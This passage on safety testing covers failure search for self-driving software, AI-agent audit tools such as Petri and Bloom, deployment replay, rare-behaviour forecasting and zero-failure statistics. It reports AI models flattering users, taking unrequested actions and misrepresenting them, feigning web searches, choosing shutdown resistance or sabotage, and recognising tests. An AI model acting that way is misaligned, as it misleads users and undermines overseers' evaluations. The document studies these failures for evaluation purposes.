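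Later work has tried to handle longer scenarios and make stronger claims. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets the sampling probabilities depend on the current situation. For the robot, the simulation might make a visitor more likely to step out only when the robot is close enough for it to matter. DNV describes a method published in 2026 that gives an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. In DNV's tests on simulated cruise control and a simulated drone, the limit was tighter than ordinary random sampling could provide.

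DNV stresses that such a limit holds only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic. In the doorway example, if teams run past the robot ten times as often as the developers assumed, the true failure probability is ten times their estimate. More simulation runs would reduce the estimate's statistical uncertainty but would not correct this error.

### 520 failures with 15 causes

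A search can also find many failures that turn out to be nearly the same. A clear recent example is *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested the planning software in Apollo, an open-source self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

They first read the code to find out how Apollo divides driving into situations, such as following a lane or turning at traffic lights, and which changes between situations it allows. They combined 30 of these changes with 32 types of behaviour by one other vehicle to make 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then altered the other vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvres, and kept the versions that scored highest on a measure of poor driving. The program recorded a failure if Apollo hit something, stayed still too long or didn't complete its mission.

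Kim and colleagues recorded 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests. They grouped these into 156 cases using Apollo's internal messages and the state of the vehicles, then examined the cases by hand and reduced them to 15 categories with different causes, 14 of them previously unknown. Each category contained between two and 88 failures, and the four largest accounted for more than half of the total.

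In one category, the search recorded the same failure 50 times with different traffic around the car. Apollo planned a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were at most 3.8 metres apart, a limit it calculated from the lane widths on its map. On one simulated road they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car failed to reach its lane and stopped. All 50 failures came from this one limit, which was 8 centimetres too strict.

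The smallest category of failures was arguably among the most serious, but a team that ranked problems by the number of failures would have dealt with it last. In two tests, Apollo hit a stationary vehicle that it had detected about 20 metres away, although it needed only about 6.5 metres to stop. The part of the software that smooths the ride had prevented it from braking hard enough.

Search programs tend to find the same failure repeatedly because they are designed to return to whatever scored well. If the robot blocks the doorway when the team runs at 4.5 metres per second, it will probably do so at 4.6 and 4.7 too, and a program that earns points for each failure can keep scoring without searching elsewhere. The number of failures it finds therefore depends on how long it stays in one area. The number of causes also depends partly on how engineers group the failures, but they can check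 their grouping by repairing a cause and running more simulations. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, which accounted for 186 of the failures, and all four problems disappeared in later simulations.

Counting distinct causes also gives a fairer comparison of methods. In nine hours, SafePlanner found ten causes and random testing found four, all in the first three hours. But these tests included only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction as Apollo, and no pedestrians, so the 15 categories are weak evidence of how Apollo would behave at a busy crossing.

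### Making variety a goal

Researchers now build variety into the search. In *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) argue that finding the worst scenario can't show that a vehicle is safe in all the others. Their genetic algorithm divides scenarios into "species" of similar ones and preserves members of each, so that one very dangerous group can't crowd out the rest.

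The result depends on what counts as similar. Two scenarios with different starting speeds and positions may end in almost the same crash, so Javanmardi and colleagues compare scenarios at their most dangerous moment, using the angles between the vehicles. For the hospital robot, a hundred runs with different loads, lighting and bed speeds might all end with a bed hitting the robot's left rear corner. A program that compared only the starting values would classify these runs as varied, while one that compared the collisions would keep one or two and search for a crash at the front.

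Grouping failures by angle works for collisions, but it would miss the difference between two failures that look alike and have different causes. For example, the robot might fail to move because it hasn't detected a bed, or because it has detected the bed and is waiting for the operator. Grouping by the software's internal messages, as Kim and colleagues did, would separate these failures if the software records those messages.

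In *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios*, Singh, van Hassel and colleagues (2024) search for scenarios that are dangerous, unexpected and reasonably probable, and report finding some at an intersection. Their measure of unexpectedness is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge whether an experienced driver would have been surprised by them.

Variety also helps in choosing which cases to test on a track, where each test is expensive. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, selected 118 cases from 55,920 recorded segments of ordinary American driving and 90 crashes. Their method spreads the cases out to include rare situations, then weights them so that together they still resemble ordinary driving. However, every case is a situation that a human driver has already met.

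### Worlds that nobody recorded

A generative world model can produce scenes that are in neither the recordings nor a list of parameters. It is a neural network that learns to predict a vehicle's next sensor readings from its latest readings and its actions. Developers start it with a recorded scene or a written description, and don't have to program each object or how it moves. The driving software responds to the generated images by steering or braking, and the model generates the next moment to match.

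*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of such models from GAIA-1, which in 2023 could generate realistic driving video from text or sensor data. By 2025, the model UMGen could generate the road map, the traffic and the car's own movement together, and another, Genesis, aimed to keep video consistent with laser-scanner data. In 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced its own world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates camera images and laser-scanner data, and Waymo's demonstrations included a tornado and an encounter with an elephant.

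In the hospital example, a developer could ask the model for a film crew in the corridor without first building cables, lamps and a director's chair. The model might add a reflective screen that the developer hadn't thought of, and so supply some of the factors missing from a written description. But the film crew will appear only if somebody requests it or a program that draws scenes at random happens to include it. The model may never produce an object that was invented after it was trained.

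A scene can also look realistic but be wrong in a way that affects the test. Suppose the model has learned that corridors end in solid walls. It might draw a realistic glass door but generate laser reflections as though the glass were brick. The simulated robot would then stop in time, and the test would miss the robot's difficulty in detecting glass.

Zhou and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed all described validating scenarios as a major challenge, because there are no standard measures of quality or relevance. They say the evidence for using the newest models as interactive simulators is early. A tornado in a demonstration shows that a model can generate unusual scenes, but not that a car would receive the same sensor data in a real tornado.

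Developers can check the model by starting it from a real drive that it hasn't trained on, repeating the car's actions, and comparing how the driving software responds to the generated data and to the recording. If the software detects a pedestrian half a second later in one than in the other, the difference matters even if people can't tell the videos apart. This works only for recorded events. For invented ones, developers can stage part of the scene, such as the reflective screen, and compare the real sensor data with the model's.

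To show that a world model finds real faults, engineers also have to trace the failure to a cause in the software and then reproduce it outside the model. If a generated flood makes the robot drive into a wall, the cause may be a fault in the robot or an error in how the model simulates water. Developers can't use the failure to calculate a failure rate either, because the flood came from a written request, which doesn't indicate how often pipes burst.

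### Choosing what to look for

| Goal | Suitable method | Useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most likely failure | Adaptive stress testing | Deciding what to repair first, or comparing two versions | It may return one path and miss other causes |
| The failure rate | Random or importance sampling | Deciding whether the system is safe enough to use | It depends on realistic probabilities |
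| A variety of failures | A search that rewards differences | Looking for unknown weaknesses early on | It may return failures that almost never happen |

Early in the robot's development, finding a variety of failures is probably the best goal, because the designers can still change a lot and don't yet have reliable probabilities. Searching for likely failures next helps them decide which repairs are urgent. Estimating a failure rate is most useful near the end, when the software no longer changes every week and the hospital has measured how often beds, crowds and emergencies occur.

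The team shouldn't use the results of a search designed for one question to answer another. SafePlanner found 520 failures in 20,635 tests, or 2.5%, but that isn't the chance that Apollo will fail on a journey, because SafePlanner deliberately searched for failures and didn't weight the results by how likely each scenario is in real driving.

### Failures that may mislead

Some simulated crashes happen only because another vehicle moves in a way that no real vehicle could. Others are unavoidable. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), who built the scenario generator CARS, measured both problems in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They replayed each crash with the other vehicle's movement unchanged, but replaced the self-driving system with a model of a careful and competent driver based on a United Nations regulation. If the careful driver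 avoided the crash, they attributed the crash to the self-driving system. They also measured how much of the time the other vehicle exceeded set limits on acceleration, sudden changes in acceleration, and sideways force.

| Generator | Crashes the careful driver avoided | Time spent beyond the motion limits |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
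| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

More than half of the crashes from each of the three rival generators were therefore weak evidence against the system under test. The exact figures depend on how the careful driver is modeled, and in the main model that driver can brake but not steer. The share for CARS was 79.7% and 97.1% with two other reference models, and only 57.5% with the main model at German roundabouts. The motion limits are also cautious, since a real car can corner harder than they allow. All the road users were vehicles, so the results don't cover pedestrians or cyclists.

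Developers shouldn't discard every simulated crash that a careful human couldn't have avoided. A computer may react faster, or might have avoided the danger by slowing down earlier. The system can also fail after the impact. Even if no driver could have avoided hitting the pedestrian in the Cruise crash, the taxi didn't have to move off with her underneath it. A program that discarded the scenario at the moment of impact would have missed this more serious failure.

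The remaining warning sign is a simulated failure that does not recur when the team repeats the scenario on a test track. The simulated floor may be more slippery than the real one, or the simulated scanner may detect people later. Or the failure may be real, and the track test missed it because a colleague playing the running nurse started half a second late. The team should measure what differed, correct the simulator and run both tests again.

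Repeating only the simulated failures on the track can reveal false alarms, but not dangers that the simulator misses. If eight out of ten failures also occur on the track, the other two were probably false alarms. The team should also stage some scenarios that the robot passed in simulation, especially those it passed narrowly. If the robot clears the doorway by half a second in the simulator but blocks it in the real corridor, the simulator may have missed similar failures in many of the other runs that the robot appeared to pass.

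## Testing AI agents in invented situations

The agent that reorders stock for the hospital pharmacy works among staff messages, database records and supplier websites, not in a corridor that developers can simulate. Nobody has an agreed list of conditions for this setting comparable to slope, light and speed. Developers can list the agent's tools and analyse how each command could cause harm, but the messages and records it receives could contain almost anything. Language models can write such messages and records, so developers now use one model to invent situations for testing another.

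### The GPT-4o update

Fixed tests can miss a problem that people have already discussed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

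OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including those that tested behaviour |
| Trial of the new version with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
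| Evaluation for sycophancy | The release process didn't include one |

OpenAI had good figures for the GPT-4o update, but its testers were uneasy about it. The company released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so they could imagine the behaviour, but nobody had created a test for it that could stop a release.

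The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial also measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial, so the trial was a poor check on that change.

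OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations and committed to blocking a release on testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good. These changes should catch another sycophantic model, but other behaviours will still have no dedicated tests.

### One model invents and another judges

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released an open-source tool called Petri in October 2025 to explore such behaviours more widely. A Petri audit uses three models: the target, which is the model under test; an auditor, which invents the situation; and a judge. It works like this:

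1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation or behaviour to explore.
2. The auditor works out the details and writes the target's standing instructions.
3. The auditor sends messages as the user. When the target calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. The auditor responds to what the target does. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
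5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception and cooperation with misuse.
6. Researchers read the transcripts that look worrying.

For the stock-ordering agent, the seed might be "See whether the agent admits a mistake when someone asks about it." The auditor could play a pharmacist who wants 40 boxes of a blood thinner by Friday. When the agent checks the supplier's website, the auditor invents a page on which the usual tablets are out of stock and tablets of twice the strength are available. If the agent orders the stronger tablets, the auditor asks, as the pharmacist, whether the order went through as usual, and the judge scores the agent's answer for honesty. The auditor invents the problem with tablet strengths without the researcher mentioning it, and nobody has to program a supplier's website.

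The auditor can therefore supply some factors that would be missing from a list of parameters. It still needs a seed to start from, and Anthropic's researchers spend most of their seed-writing time brainstorming. They draw on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues, and include situations that may matter only for more capable models. They then try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, and read the transcripts. If a seed is vague, the auditor tends to fill the gaps with implausible details.

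Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors each used every seed on each target, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, which had more often helped with dangerous requests or lied to users about what they had done. The clearest discovery was that xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

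These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. An average depends on how many seeds give the target an opportunity to misbehave, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary. The same stock-ordering agent would look less honest if half the seeds gave it an opportunity to hide a mistake than if a tenth did.

Petri 3.0 appeared in May 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports that Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit, at the same time. The new version separates the auditor's software from the target's, so researchers can change either one alone. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

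### Measuring one behaviour with Bloom

Once an audit has revealed a behaviour, developers usually want to know how often it occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a second Anthropic tool, which measures this. A researcher describes one behaviour, with example transcripts if there are any. First, a model works out what the description means and how the behaviour might arise. Second, a model invents many scenarios that could elicit it. Third, a model acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and the tools. Finally, a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set. Researchers report the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

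Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, including committing sabotage when instructed and encouraging users' delusions. They generated three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour in each model, or 19,200 in all. Designing and generating the tests took only a few days. Researchers can set how varied the scenarios are. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains only ten distinct scenarios, plus four variants of each.

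To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means both put the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Agreement was strongest for very low and very high scores, which suits a measure that counts only clear cases. But 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

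They also instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or defending the moral worth of objects, and Bloom could tell these models from unmodified ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, but in the transcripts the unmodified model promoted itself about as much. The test favoured Bloom, because the researchers gave it the same description of each behaviour that they had used to instruct the model. It shows that Bloom can measure a behaviour somebody has described. Petri is the tool for finding behaviours that nobody has described, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* now runs Bloom's method on Petri's software.

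Judges are less reliable when the result depends on facts. Gupta and colleagues don't recommend Bloom for checking whether code works or whether an agent completed its task. A judge could recognise that the stock-ordering agent was evasive, but someone should check separately whether it ordered the right number of tablets.

### The inventing model's habits

The situations an auditor model invents reflect what that model tends to write. When Gupta and colleagues had several models invent questions for a test of political bias, Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model, while GPT-5's were largely neutral. Letting the question-writing model search the web also made the questions more neutral.

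The choice of model to play the user also affects the results. One of the ten odd behaviours was growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. The modified model scored only one point higher than the unmodified one when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points higher when other models did. A team using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was almost absent. Even the amount of reasoning the inventing model did before writing could change which targets looked worst.

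Using several auditor models helps, as in Petri 2.0, but they may still share habits because models learn from much of the same writing. For example, an invented pharmacist will probably send a clear, complete request, while a real one might write "same as last time but the small ones", then answer the agent's question four hours later from someone else's account.

The seeds also leave some combinations of circumstances untested. In 2026 Anthropic reported that it had failed to anticipate serious misbehaviour by its models in its pre-release audits, because it had never tested the combination of circumstances in which the misbehaviour occurred.

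### Replaying real conversations

Developers who already have a model in use can avoid some invention by replaying what people really asked it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
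2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed grading procedure, and record the rates as predictions.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations and compare.

Few safety tests include a step like the fifth, which checks whether the test was right. Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their software after the model's release. Their predictions for the other models were retrospective.

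Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven of the 13. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15.

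For GPT-5.4, the much simpler method of assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did nearly as well as replay. It gave a better prediction in nine of the 20 categories, and replay wasn't more accurate on average. Replay was better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most, but developers don't know beforehand which they will be.

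The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real service, rather than to changes in what people asked. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release, although this is a single discovery, made in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour.

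Replay is harder for agents, because a new model may call tools that the old one didn't. The hospital can't let a trial version place real orders, and yesterday's stock counts have already changed. OpenAI tried the method on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used a coding agent, using another model to simulate the tool results. This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool results and read-only connections to other services. A separate model then compared real and simulated sessions in pairs to identify the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. The hospital could similarly give the simulator last month's stock records and saved copies of suppliers' pages.

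Anthropic also reuses real sessions. Its April 2026 report on a new model includes an evaluation of destructive behaviour that resamples transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code.

Outsiders without access to private conversations can use public ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

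Replay can't include requests that people will make only once they have the new model. If the hospital lets its agent approve payments for the first time, no old conversation will contain an attempt to talk it into paying a false invoice. Replay can also miss rare behaviour, and OpenAI doesn't expect its tests to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

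A behaviour that never appears in 1,000 tests may still appear among a million requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely this is by using more information from each test. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so every request has an elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that it leads to the behaviour. A request that has produced only good responses so far might have a *p* of one in 10,000. Most of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest *p*, and a larger deployment will contain requests with even higher values.

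Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values predicts that the highest scores follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the one known as the Gumbel pattern, in which a plot of the highest scores is roughly a straight line:

ln *S* = *a* × score + *b*

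Here *S* is the share of requests with a higher score, and *a* and *b* are constants found by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a deployment of *n* requests, the worst one should be roughly the one-in-*n* case, so the next step is to set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

worst score = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

(The paper prints −*b* instead of +*b* here, which doesn't follow from its previous line.) Reversing the first formula gives the probability:

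worst *p* = exp(−exp(−worst score))

Suppose the hospital tests the stock-ordering agent on 1,000 requests, looking for orders ten times too large. The worst request has a *p* of 0.1%, the tenth worst has a *p* of 0.01%, and the line fits both. The tenth worst of 1,000 is the one-in-100 case. This makes *a* about −8.0 and *b* about −22.4, and each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75:

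| Requests | −ln *p* for the worst request | *p* for the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% (forecast) |

So among 100,000 requests, the hospital should expect one that would produce a tenfold order in about 1 of every 50 attempts. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 goes wrong is higher, because the small risks from the other requests add up. Even if every request had a *p* of only one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

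Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and checked the forecasts against the remaining requests. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst *p* in 86% of cases. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

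They also forecast how likely a model was to choose a harmful option, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the model had never favoured the harmful option in the small test.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can show that a behaviour needs attention before release, but it can't guarantee that the behaviour will happen less than once a year. The forecast also depends on just ten scores, so one unusual request can change it a lot. The researchers never checked a forecast beyond 100,000 requests for the worst *p*. They also assumed that people would send the same mix of requests after release as in the test, which would be false if an attacker changed tactics.

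Measuring *p* can also take a lot of computation. Researchers can calculate *p* for one exact sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, but for an agent's actions they generally have to repeat the request many times. Even 100 repetitions are too few to reliably detect a *p* of one in 10,000. The hospital could save effort by dropping requests that are clearly not among the worst.

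Developers can also search directly for requests that cause a behaviour, as they search for crashes in a driving simulator. Jones and colleagues warn that such a search may find requests too rare to matter or miss common ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a compromise from March 2026, which is to search for whole categories of request that reliably cause trouble. Forecasting and searching both require somebody to define the behaviour first. Neither can estimate the unseen mass, which is the total probability of kinds of event that haven't appeared yet.

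### When a model recognises a test

All these results could mislead if a model behaves better in a test than in use, and models can often tell the difference. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently, but a good score on a recognisable test is weaker evidence than the same score on a realistic one.

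Researchers have therefore tried to make invented situations more realistic. Petri 2.0 has another model check each of the auditor's messages and request a rewrite if the message seems implausible. With this check and better seeds, Claude models mentioned being in a test less often, by a median of 47%. That measure covers only what a model writes, and Anthropic has no firm evidence yet about models recognizing a test without saying so. PyPI's *Dish*, an add-on for Petri, goes further by running the audit inside real coding software, with its usual instructions and tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar extension that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company.

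Realism can make a test harder to interpret. The more realistic Petri scenarios often put the opportunity to misbehave later in the conversation, among routine material, and some models then took fewer unrequested actions. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that the models had sometimes missed the opportunity. If the stock-ordering agent does not respond to a bribe offered on page six of a supplier's price list, the hospital should check whether the agent opened that page.

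## Estimating what is still undiscovered

Whether to stop searching for hazards and deploy the system depends on which hazards remain undiscovered. Nobody can count these directly, but tests give indirect evidence, such as how long the system has run without an accident and how often new hazards still turn up.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the hospital robot has made *n* deliveries without injuring anybody. If the true chance of an injury is *p* per delivery, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how many deliveries it needs, the hospital sets this chance to 5%:

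(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. To show with 95% confidence that the robot injures somebody in fewer than one in 100,000 deliveries, the hospital needs about 300,000 deliveries without an injury. Ten robots making a combined 100 deliveries a day would need more than eight years to make that many.

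*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a required distance of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. American drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the required distance without an injury is about 3.9 million miles.

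A clean record gives only an upper limit on the rate. To estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. That number is (1.96 / 0.2)², where 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

Good systems will also often fail under this rule. A car exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. Developers can't make up for a failure by driving further. Betschinske and colleagues explain that each extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. Developers could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but would then need about 4.7/*p* trials, or 435 million miles.

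Fleets can now cover such distances. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026. A Waymo analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026 covered more than 270 million miles through June. But the rule applies only to an unchanged system, and crash reports from four cities between June 2025 and April 2026 list three versions of Waymo's software. *Certified Control* (2021) notes that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence. Developers might argue that a change can't affect safety, but they would have to do so for every update. Waymo also drove most of these miles after putting its cars into service, so the miles couldn't have informed the decision to deploy them.

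The rule's great advantage is that nobody has to know what might cause an accident. If the test resembles real use, it includes unknown dangers in the right proportions.

### Splitting the target

Most test deliveries are uneventful. Developers can save time by breaking an accident into a chain of events and testing the more frequent links.

One way to reduce the testing needed is to set a limit on the hazardous behaviour instead of the injury. Suppose the hospital accepts one injury from an abrupt stop per million deliveries. Someone is walking close behind the robot in a tenth of abrupt stops, collides with it in a fifth of those cases, and is hurt in half of the collisions. Multiplying these shares gives one injury per 100 abrupt stops, so the hospital can accept one abrupt stop per 10,000 deliveries. It can check this with 30,000 deliveries without an abrupt stop, instead of three million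 without an injury.

ISO 21448 includes a similar calculation as an example. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) identify several problems with it in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. Different behaviours can cause the same harm, so developers have to add up the risks from each. If the robot can also injure people by turning into them, abrupt stops can't use up the whole allowance. The shares also depend on the system. In the paper's example, ice falls from a truck onto an automated car, and a car that uses highways more will be behind trucks more often. Likewise, new software might send the robot along a busier corridor, where somebody is close behind it in three stops out of ten.

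A second way is to measure separately how often a triggering condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, consider a car that drives along a straight road at constant speed and has to brake for stationary objects:

collisions per km = objects per km × chance of failing to brake in time for an object

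To show that a car has less than one collision per million kilometres, the developers can show that objects appear less than once per 1,000 km and that the car's chance of failing to detect one in time is below 1 in 1,000. If both true rates are half these limits, 15,922 detection samples and about 26,500 km of road data give the developers at least an 80% chance of proving that each rate is below its limit. The chances of error add up, so allowing an 8% chance of error for detection and 2% for the road data gives 90% confidence overall. A direct test with the same confidence would take 2.3 million km without a collision. The developers can also reuse the road data when they change the detection software.

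The samples have to represent what happens on the road. If developers collect only cases where the car's sensors reported something, they will miss objects the sensors never detect. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that braking for no reason is harmless.

Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If the robot's scanner and camera each miss one person in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Testing each sensor separately would take about 3,000 encounters, instead of the three million needed to test them together. But if a cabinet hides a person from both sensors, the errors are not independent, and the calculation can be badly wrong. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing test distance, including these, and found none that could fully replace road testing.

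Splitting the target has a serious disadvantage for finding unknown events. Putze and colleagues' corrected formula adds up the risk from every identified combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event, on the assumption that harm arises in no other way. Vaicenavicius and colleagues acknowledge that brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare for a "perfect storm" of conditions in a system whose workings nobody understands. Developers who split the target therefore save time on the triggers they know about, but lose some of the chance that a long test would expose others.

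### Good-Turing estimation

Good-Turing estimation deals directly with kinds of event that haven't appeared yet. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. The method estimates the unseen mass, or the total probability of these missing kinds:

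unseen mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose hospital staff log 2,000 interruptions to the robot and sort them by cause. Sixty causes appear only once. The estimated unseen mass is 60 / 2,000, or 3%, so about three in every 100 future interruptions should have a cause that isn't in the log.

This works because each entry in the log can be treated as if it were the next event. Its cause would be new only if no other entry shared it. That is true of 60 of the 2,000 entries, so 3% of these hypothetical next events would have a new cause. Unlike capture-recapture, which compares two teams' lists of hazards, this method needs only one log in which events can repeat.

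The estimate is rough, mainly because of random error. Its bias, or average error in one direction, shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), so it hardly matters with 2,000 observations. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovering knowledge with AI, gives general error bounds that shrink roughly as 1/√*n*, which is about 2 percentage points here, though the actual error may be smaller. Even if no cause appeared exactly once and the estimate were zero, the hospital couldn't rule out a deadly event that occurs in one interruption out of 100,000.

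The hospital also can't tell from the 3% how many causes are missing. There might be 600 causes that each account for one interruption in 20,000, or 60,000 that each account for one in two million. Most of them may be harmless, so the 3% is an estimated upper limit on the share of interruptions that will be both new and hazardous. *STADS* (2018) applies similar reasoning to software testing. It treats test inputs like animals that an ecologist catches, and uses the chance that the next input belongs to a new species as a measure of residual risk.

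The formula assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same conditions as future use. A log from summer weekdays can't be used to estimate how much is still undiscovered on winter nights. A film crew that blocks a corridor for three days may cause 40 interruptions, but the staff should record the visit as one event. Otherwise "film crew" would not count as a cause seen once, even though the hospital has met only one crew. The staff should also leave out simulations that deliberately make dangerous conditions more common, as importance sampling does, because the formula doesn't correct for this.

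### How categories change the answer

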